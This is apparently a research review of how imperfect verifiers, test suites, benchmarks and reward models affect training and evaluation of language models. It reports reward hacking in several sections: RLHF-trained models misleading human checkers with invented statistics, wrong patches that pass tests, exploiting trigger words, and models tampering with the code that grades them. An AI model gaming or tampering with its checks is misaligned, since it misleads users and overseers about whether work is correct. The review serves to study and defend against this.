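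In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people with less time and expertise than those above, to see whether training a model on human-like approval made its errors harder for them to catch. In one task, the model answered a two-option question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, which checkers had three minutes to assess. In the other, the model wrote a program, and checkers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

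The researchers automated the scoring during training. For the reading questions, they used reward models that imitated human judgments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly write a couple of simple tests. Afterwards, 45 people checked answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The table counts only questions that the model got wrong both times.

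| Task | Training reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | General human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Human verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In the second row's setting, people's verdicts after training were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance.

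The worked argument made the errors harder to see. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, but after training they were consistent and supported by invented statistics or selective quotations. The model's programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so people relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all of those tests, even though training had never used them.

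Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because people used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models misled people far less often. The study's main limits are that the models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters, and that people had little time. People could answer the reading questions reliably without a time limit, since untimed readers had supplied the correct answers.

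In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, a 2024 OpenAI paper, Kirchner and colleagues first showed that rewarding a model only for correct final answers could make its solutions to grade-school problems harder to follow. They then trained a small verifier alongside a larger model that played two roles. The larger model earned reward when the verifier accepted its solution, which had to be correct in the "helpful" role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. The verifier learned from the sneaky role's attempts to fool it.

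As training went on, people working under a time limit became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, although the reward had come from a small model. They became less accurate at checking the sneaky ones. The method therefore gives people clearer solutions only if the developer can keep the model in the helpful role, and the training for that role relied on knowing the correct answers.

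## Measured accuracy of test suites and formal specifications

A program that passes its tests is right about the inputs they cover, and anything beyond that is inference.

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list, or nothing if there isn't one. A model writes this Python function, which sorts the list and returns the last value but one:

```python
def second_largest(values):
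    values.sort()
    return values[-2]
```

| Input | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10, 40, 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5, −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4, 9, 9 | 4 | 9 |
| 7 | nothing | crash |

The function would pass a suite with only the first three tests, but it fails the full table. Adding random tests might not help much, because the largest value in a random list rarely appears twice.

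No test suite can cover every possible list, but it can aim to cover every requirement. The last two rows are included because the task mentions distinct values and lists with no answer. The function also reorders the caller's list, which no requirement addresses. A corrected version that still did so would pass all five tests, because they check only the returned value. Whether the reordering matters depends on the rest of the software.

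Tests can also check for more than the task requires. If the task description had left out the word "distinct", the fourth test would reject programs that followed the description exactly. A test that called a helper function by name would reject every correct program without that helper. The same suite can therefore accept incorrect programs because it checks too little (false positives) and reject correct ones because its tests are too specific (false negatives).

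### What happens when tests are added

In an early test-suite audit, researchers in 2023 expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. Gupta and Joshi report that measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model was allowed.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a similar comparison on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version has about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. A small coding model attempted each exercise 16 times, and 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

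The extended tests contain mistakes too, and some of the programs that failed them were correct. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that earned reward from the original tests during training but failed the extended ones, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Most of the others had failed because an extended test rejected correct code, used an input that the exercise ruled out, required one of several reasonable conventions, or hit a resource limit. The confirmed share was 68.8% under the first set of rules and fell as Zhang found more defective tests. The 47.6% figure is still uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 36% to 61%) because many of the programs came from a few exercises. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

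These errors differ from the random ones in the theory because a suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. They are also concentrated in certain exercises. In sampling before training, Zhang found false positives on 77 of 250 exercises. On those 77, 46% of the programs that later earned reward failed the extended tests, compared with 2% on the rest. The average error rate therefore describes neither group well. Even so, training on the thin tests did not measurably reduce held-out accuracy in Zhang's runs.

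### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether models can fix real software. Each problem pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the code change that resolved it. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to evaluate its solution. Some of these tests fail until the issue is fixed, and others check that the rest of the software still works. A solution must pass them all.

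The project's developers had written those tests to check their own change, so the tests sometimes rejected other correct solutions. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove problems with such tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress in coding.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company gave it up in February 2026. The best score had crept from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems. It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

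| Flaw | Share of audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check behavior missing from the description | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One problem asks for a diagram tool to use Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails before any test runs. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three issues with one mathematical function. The tests cover all three, including two that the description omits.

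The 59.4% covers only problems that OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them, so it isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. The faulty problems number 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were impossible and all the others were sound, a perfect model would score about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that models had already reached.

Some models did solve problems of this kind, apparently because they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these need a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the Django project had added it in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

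The two faults make each other worse, because an over-specific test rejects good solutions from models that have never seen the original fix and accepts them from models that have. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew that advice as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 27.4% of the problems as broken. Experienced engineers, five to a problem, marked 34.1%. The two reviews differed most over thin tests, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents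 in only 4.1%. Thin tests are easier to miss, perhaps because they produce only passes and leave reviewers no failed attempts to investigate, as over-strict tests do.

### Wrong patches that pass, and tests meant to stop them

OpenAI's audits mostly found tests that reject correct work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured the opposite error by asking language models for wrong patches (code changes) that would still pass. It then ran each passing patch alongside the original fix to check whether the two behaved differently.

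On 49 problems from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the original fix for 22.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0% when it wasn't shown part of the original fix. A patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong, and the difference appeared on an input described in the issue for only 8.2% of problems with Sonnet 4 and 21.8% with Sonnet 5.5. Rajan's first version reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but for three of the 14 problems behind that figure, the only passing "wrong" patch was actually the correct fix.

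These figures depend on the attacker as much as on the tests. Models that are simply trying to do well submit far fewer wrong patches that pass. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches by leading models on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. In a set of 873 training examples that had passed tests, 6.9% were confirmed as wrong. Language models made the final judgments in both cases, and both percentages are probably underestimates. Gupta and Joshi report exploit rates from 0% to 22.3% across 13 frontier models acting as agents that use tools and are graded by scripts.

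When Rajan had a model write extra tests to catch the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result (61.9%) failed on the correct fix. The ones Rajan rechecked had ordinary bugs, such as importing from the wrong place or asserting the reverse of the documented behavior. Adding the faulty tests to the suite would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

A language model judge was little help in sorting good tests from bad. Its verdict that a new test blocked a wrong patch was correct in 31 of the 61 cases that could be checked by running the test. In one run, the judge marked seven of eight problems as fixed, but execution confirmed only one.

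Rajan now keeps a test only if the original fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. In one training set, 290 of 324 wrong patches have such a test. But the test may still reject a third program that solves the problem in another way, because the standard involves only two programs. Even after the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 problems, Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled problems.

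### What a maintainer would accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the judgment of maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, or "merges". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by AI models without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them.

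METR therefore divides the models' merge rates by 0.68, so a model that had 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so they are false positives by any standard. Others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and these are false positives only if the goal is code that a project would accept. METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what models can do, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would.

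The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. That seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. But maintainers can reject a patch that works, so the tests may have wrongly failed some patches that the maintainers then rejected for other reasons.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, scores patches on whether a maintainer would merge them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, turning their standards into a list of criteria. Ordinary tests check behavior. Other criteria limit which files a patch may touch, or require the model's own tests to fail on the original, broken code. A language model judges qualities such as readability. A patch that misses any criterion marked as a "blocker" scores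 zero.

One task requires a C++ program to print every warning through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old error stream for the rest. The program prints the same text either way, so no test of its output could detect the difference. The patch fails the maintainer's criteria because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` might affect only the first line of these warnings.

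A language model can adapt the tests to each solution before they run, so that they don't penalize harmless differences such as a function's name. This would deal with the `get_annotation` problem, provided the model doesn't also weaken the test. Task authors looked for errors in both directions by trying to pass the tests with a deliberately bad solution and writing a valid but unusual one to see if it failed. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

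Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version. It also gives more weight to thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a developer should infer, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the request doesn't mention. Claude Opus 5.5, the top model at launch, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. Because the tasks and the criteria changed together, these drops can't be attributed to stricter grading alone.

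In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project had merged. Reviewers often found unhandled cases in the merged code, and in one project an AI agent found a security hole. Maintainers can therefore approve flawed code too, though their approval is a stricter standard than passing the tests.

### Formal proofs of the wrong statement

A formal proof can cover every input. In the proof-checking software Lean, a core program called the kernel checks proofs. If the kernel accepts a proof that `second_largest` returns the right value for every list, no list is left to test. But somebody has to define "the right value". If they write "second-largest value" instead of "second-largest distinct value", the kernel will accept a proof for a function that counts duplicates separately.

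Lean's conventions make such slips easy. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. The claim that n − 1 is less than n is true in ordinary arithmetic, but for Lean's natural numbers it fails at n = 0, so nobody can prove it for all n. The claim that a − b is never negative is false for integers but automatically true for Lean's natural numbers, so a proof of it is uninformative.

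In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and produced 4,833 findings. Many findings are warnings about a risky pattern, one statement can trigger several, and the audit counted 13 overlapping versions of the benchmarks separately (about 10,000 problems in all), so the total is not a count of wrong statements. The software proved that something was wrong in 398 cases, for example by finding numbers that contradict the supposed theorem. Just over half of these cases came from one benchmark, ProverBench, and nearly all of those were axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

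The errors lower some scores and raise others. Two proof-writing models solved none of 20 problems that had proven defects and were unprovable as written. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the original problems, and repairing them lowered the models' scores. An AI system solved one problem in a well-known collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems by proving a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the trivial proof appeared. Errors in the checking software are a separate risk. At least three proofs claimed for one model relied on a bug that has since been fixed.

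Automatic checks can't determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. On 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the mismatches between the informal and formal versions. Only 24% of its warnings were correct, however, so people still had to sort out the false ones.

Training could also use formal proof to check answers to ordinary mathematics questions. A model translates the question and a proposed answer into a Lean statement, and the verifier accepts the answer if a prover can prove that statement. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for one such system, so about one accepted answer in six was wrong. A sound kernel can't prevent such errors if the translation has changed the question.

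A common safeguard is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare it with the original. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals that passed this comparison even though two of its assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of the statement would have been worthless. The project added a check that swaps the conclusion for an arbitrary one and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions are probably contradictory. The check can't detect assumptions that are consistent but different from the ones the author meant.

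## Training experiments on tasks with known answers

To find out what a policy learns from a verifier's mistakes, researchers take a task with known answers, add controlled errors to a correct verifier, train a policy with it, and score the policy's answers against the known ones. Testing the verifier on a fixed set of answers can't show what the policy will learn.

### Random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their theory on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 problems, using GRPO with groups of eight attempts and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Unit tests gave the true verdict on each attempt, and a program then flipped some verdicts at random. They trained each policy for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems.

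| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as the theory predicts. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly complete for a verifier only slightly worse than chance. Rad and colleagues suspect that the length limit contributed. Failing policies may write longer answers, and answers that hit the limit got no reward even if they were heading toward a correct solution, which would lower J further.

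The theory predicts the size of the gains less well. At a success rate of 12.8%, it predicts that learning starts at 52% of full speed with J = 0.7, 52% with J = 0.3 and only false negatives, and 23% with J = 0.3 and only false positives. The actual gains were, in the same order, 73%, 40% and 23% of the gain with a perfect verifier. False positives did reduce the gain more than false negatives at the same J, but the first two gains should have been closer. Small groups may be part of the reason. If every problem had a 12.8% success rate, a verifier that rejects 70% of correct answers would accept nothing in 73% of groups of eight, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. The J = 0.7 verifier would accept nothing in 6% of groups.

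The runs were also too short to test whether a policy trained with a noisy verifier eventually catches up. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about this.

Random errors reduce accuracy much more in other training setups. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues used a drift penalty and a fixed amount of training, and that accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Those runs also left out clipping, a standard safeguard in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about six points, so the setup caused some of the loss.

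### Errors that cover a whole question

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped rewards by question instead of by attempt, so every correct attempt at a selected question got 0 and every wrong attempt got 1. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were flipped. With 50% flipped, it learned nothing, as expected when J = 0.

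What a policy learns from one question affects how it answers others, and most of the questions were scored correctly. If the policy had learned each question separately, it would have unlearned the 40% with flipped scores. It also had little chance to memorize those questions. The 150 steps that Lv and colleagues plot covered at most about 19,000 of the 57,000 training questions, so the policy probably saw few of them twice.

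A jump from 5% to 72% in 150 steps also suggests that the model already had most of the ability it needed. Lv and colleagues tested this by ignoring the answers and rewarding only phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell because the solutions became so long that they ran out of space before reaching an answer. A noisy reward may therefore be enough to bring out step-by-step reasoning that a model can already do, but not to teach it something new.

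Llama-3.1-8B had less existing ability for training to bring out. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped, although J = 0.4 should only slow learning. Lv and colleagues found that it did poorly even with correct rewards.

Studies disagree about which kind of flip is worse. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping single attempts barely affects the final result. But Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), found that flipping 10% of single attempts lowered scores on code by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by at most two. A method that compares attempts within a group could produce this pattern. If all eight attempts in a group fail, flipping the whole group gives them all a reward of 1, so every advantage is still zero. Flipping just one gives that wrong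 attempt an advantage of +2.65. Lv and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, which doesn't compare attempts in this way.

### Answer keys that contain the model's own mistakes

A wrong answer key does more damage if the policy is already inclined to give that wrong answer. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems, with one of the model's own wrong answers as the key to each. The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when it trained with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on harder competition problems. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

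The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the right ones, because the model could easily repeat its own mistakes. Given several attempts at each problem, the model also solved fewer problems than it had before training.

Results were worse still when every key was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, with accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model.

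*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) seems to contradict this. It replaced answer keys with each model's most common wrong answer and found that Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the keys were wrong. Llama models learned to earn high reward but did poorly on new problems. Part of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Zhu and Kang's policy also beat the untrained model when it had one attempt per problem, so it would have looked robust without a second policy trained on correct keys for comparison.

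Real answer keys have errors too. Zhu and Kang took 600 tasks from BIRD, a set of questions that a model answers by writing a database query, and corrected the 372 that were wrong. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the originals. Each model trained on the 600 tasks ten times, so unlike the policy in Lv's experiment, it had many chances to learn the mistakes.

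### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues built verifiers whose errors depended on the answer's content. They trained two open models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can always compute the true answer, and used a verifier with a different flaw in each run. Training lasted 500 steps. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
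|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Always correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

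The two trigger words had different effects because they appeared in different kinds of answers. A policy that learned to use "Certainly" put it at the start of an otherwise normal solution. Soon nearly every attempt earned full reward, and learning stalled. A policy that learned to use "python" wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the program's output, since it couldn't run code. Training reinforced this until the policy almost never got a sum right.

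The verifier's error rate before training did not reliably predict how good the trained policy would be. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted near misses and restricted it to accept them only on one side of the true answer. This stricter verifier made fewer errors before training, but the policies trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because accepting near misses on only one side rewards the policy for skewing its answers in that direction, whereas accepting them on both sides still leads it to target the true answer.

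Even an extreme false negative rate did less harm. One verifier rejected every answer in English, and at first almost all answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. A policy can learn to avoid false negatives if the verifier still accepts some correct answers, but not if it rejects every answer in a subject.

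To exploit a flaw, a policy also has to produce the text that triggers it during training. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so its run looked normal. When the verifier accepted wrong answers with "python" only half the time, the policies stopped exploiting the flaw and learned almost as well as with a correct verifier.

These are artificial flaws in a simple task, though the pattern was the same in a 32-billion-parameter model. They also explain why noise can be nearly harmless in one experiment and ruinous in another, because the damage depends on how widely the same bad behavior is rewarded. Random flips don't consistently favor any wrong answer. Flipping a whole question does favor wrong answers to it, but the only general lesson is "answer wrongly", and the other questions penalize that. Keys built from a model's own mistakes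 reward faulty reasoning that it already uses on many questions. A trigger word works on every question, so nothing else in training penalizes using it.

### The dispute over random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to their answers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gain largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, a competition held after the model's training data was collected.

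Random rewards have J = 0, so the theory predicts aimless drift. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gain.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% of the token's current probability. A token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%. A token at 90% has an upper limit of 108%, so clipping never stops it from rising but does stop it from falling below 72%. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but this asymmetry would shift the model toward what it already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, and scores would rise if such reasoning were more accurate than the model's other approaches.

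*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Random rewards might then just help the model recall answers. To test this, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards made its performance collapse. This is good evidence that memorization inflated the MATH-500 result. It doesn't rule out other causes, because the new problems were also so hard that the model rarely solved them, and the researchers had to replace pass/fail rewards with a more detailed score.

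The third explanation, from *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), is that random rewards do less harm to stronger models. A policy that is right 80% of the time has few wrong attempts for a random reward to reinforce. The paper calculates that the clipping effect is too small for a model to learn from, and finds that clipping mainly makes the policy's choices less varied. It also reports gains in models other than Qwen, after training on data that Qwen2.5-Math is believed not to have seen.

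Later experiments suggest that memorization does not fully explain why random rewards can help. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) grouped tasks by whether a model might have seen them and by how good it already was at them. Random rewards helped both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on unseen tasks they were already good at, but helped neither on hard logic puzzles.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the model-strength explanation directly in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general training on web text and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on more specialized data. Each version wrote a set of attempts at synthetic arithmetic problems, and Mao and colleagues assigned the attempts random rewards. They then trained both versions on the same attempts and rewards, 16 times for each combination.

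| Attempts written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same attempts, so the number of wrong attempts that happened to get a reward can't be the full explanation. A single run can also be misleading. One run in the table reached 80%, but the average gain in that row was 4.5 points, so most runs must have gained little or lost ground.

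In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the math questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best random-reward run raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model can't have learned mathematics from meaningless questions and random rewards, so some runs probably happened to reinforce a way of working that it was already capable of and that the instruction brought out.

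Mao and colleagues call this potential "reachability", meaning how far a model can improve from its current state under a given kind of training. Models with the same current accuracy can differ widely in reachability. Two versions of OLMo-2 both started at 3.5% on the arithmetic problems, but after training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. Versions ranked in a similar order when Mao and colleagues used ordinary training on written solutions with the numbers hidden, which suggests that clipping isn't essential.

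Memorization probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, and existing but unused ability explains gains on new problems. How random rewards bring out that ability is still unclear. Shao and colleagues also reported large gains from training on wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16.4% of those "wrong" answers were correct. When they removed those correct answers, training on the rest helped no more than rewarding the format. This correction doesn't affect the random-reward result, because random rewards don't depend on an answer key.

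The dispute casts doubt on much other research. Gupta and Joshi found that of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. If a new verifier raises Qwen's score on an old benchmark, a random reward might have done nearly as well. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers compare the verifier with a random reward and with a reward for format alone, and test at least one other family of models.

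### Real verifiers as rewards

Correcting the false negatives of rule-based answer checkers, which are correct answers marked wrong, gives a modest gain. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to recheck answers the rules had rejected. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, average accuracy after training was 54.5% with TinyV and 51.8% without it. Policies trained with TinyV also learned faster early on.

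Replacing the rules entirely with a language model is riskier. With the judge that Huang and colleagues trained, which accepted a single opening brace, rewards began to diverge from the policy's true accuracy around step 450. In their runs, the policy did not exploit a verifier that outputs only a score, without a written judgment. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy came to give the same short, empty phrase in 94% of its outputs because the judge accepted it. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into blank answers, and the behavior became fixed within about 170 steps.

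Weak judges can also fail less dramatically. Plesner and colleagues found that a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter verifier stalled at a best reward of 0.70, compared with 0.87 for a 30-billion-parameter verifier. Yan and colleagues found that judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Those thresholds come from one experiment, and Egashira's results show that the outcome of training can depend heavily on the kind of error a judge makes.

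Thin test suites did little harm. Zhang's policy received 8.37 points more training reward with these tests, while its accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20 points. The reward given to wrong programs didn't grow over 800 steps. Most of it came from gaps in the tests for particular exercises, so the policy had no general exploit to learn.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examined a different case, a flaw that spans a whole set of tasks. It used logic puzzles in which a model had to find a rule that sorts examples into groups. The verifier checked only whether the examples ended up in the right groups. From about step 250, reward kept rising without a matching rise in true performance, as models listed which examples belonged to each group instead of finding the rule.

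The most direct flaw is a test that the model can change. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), Wu and Tang let models edit the program that evaluated their code. The models failed when they first tried to tamper with it and gave up for a while, but later they tried again and succeeded. By the end, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, tampered in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. This happened most readily when honest success was rare.

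Not every model finds such a flaw. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two of eight models learned to tamper with their tests through reinforcement learning alone. Another six first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained tampering. Two of these, both Qwen models, were tampering within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B resisted tampering even after learning from the examples.

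There is little comparable evidence for agents that work through long tasks with tools. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, found audits of the verifiers for such tasks but no experiments on how the verifiers' errors affect training. Zhu and Kang's database experiment comes closest, since the models could run a query and revise it over several turns. The verifier compared the final query's results with those of the reference query.

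### Why a much better verifier may add so little

*xVerify* (2025) introduced a verifier that is far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker at matching answers to a key. Gupta and Joshi report that using it as a reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

The errors it fixed may have done little to slow training. For example, a rule-based checker might reject 10% of correct answers at random and accept no wrong ones. If half of all attempts are correct, learning would run at 90% of full speed under the theory of random errors. Removing every error would shorten training by about a tenth, which may not visibly change accuracy once progress has slowed.

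Policies also adapt to the checker. If it accepts only boxed answers, the policy soon learns to box them, and many of the earlier false negatives disappear. For this reason, the verifier with the format flaw in Egashira's experiment lowered Qwen's score by only 0.4 points. A fixed test set still contains all the awkward formats, so results on it overstate how much a better verifier will help during training.

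The policy can't adapt as easily when the reference answer itself contains a phrase that the rules fail to match. Every correct attempt at that question may then be marked wrong, in which case the question provides no training signal for GRPO. That may be why TinyV, which was built for such cases, gained more than xVerify. But the two experiments used different models and data, and differences of a point or two can come from chance.

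A better verifier matters much more if the old one has an exploitable flaw. The gap between the "python" verifier and a correct one was 85 points.

### Rewards for individual steps

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude to review correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of them. Process rewards, which are meant to catch these cases, can also be exploited. *VeriGate* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the scores of a process reward model instead of on final answers, and the policy's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

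Combining the two kinds of check is safer. *VeriGate* avoided the collapse by using the process reward model only when every attempt in a group was wrong, so a high step score couldn't put a wrong answer ahead of a correct one.

*Beyond Correctness* ranks correct answers by how well the process reward model rates their steps and discards the bottom half. This removed 65.9% of the flawed answers, only somewhat better than the roughly 50% that discarding half at random would remove. By these figures, the flawed share falls from 26% to about 18% among the answers it keeps.

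*Cliff* (2026) has a second model, the teacher, look for the first mistake in each solution. During training, the teacher agreed with the answer checker on 85% to 90% of solutions. Some disagreements are intended, since the teacher can reject a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. Others must be the teacher's errors, and a weaker teacher disagreed more often. The agreement rate alone doesn't show how many disagreements are of each kind.

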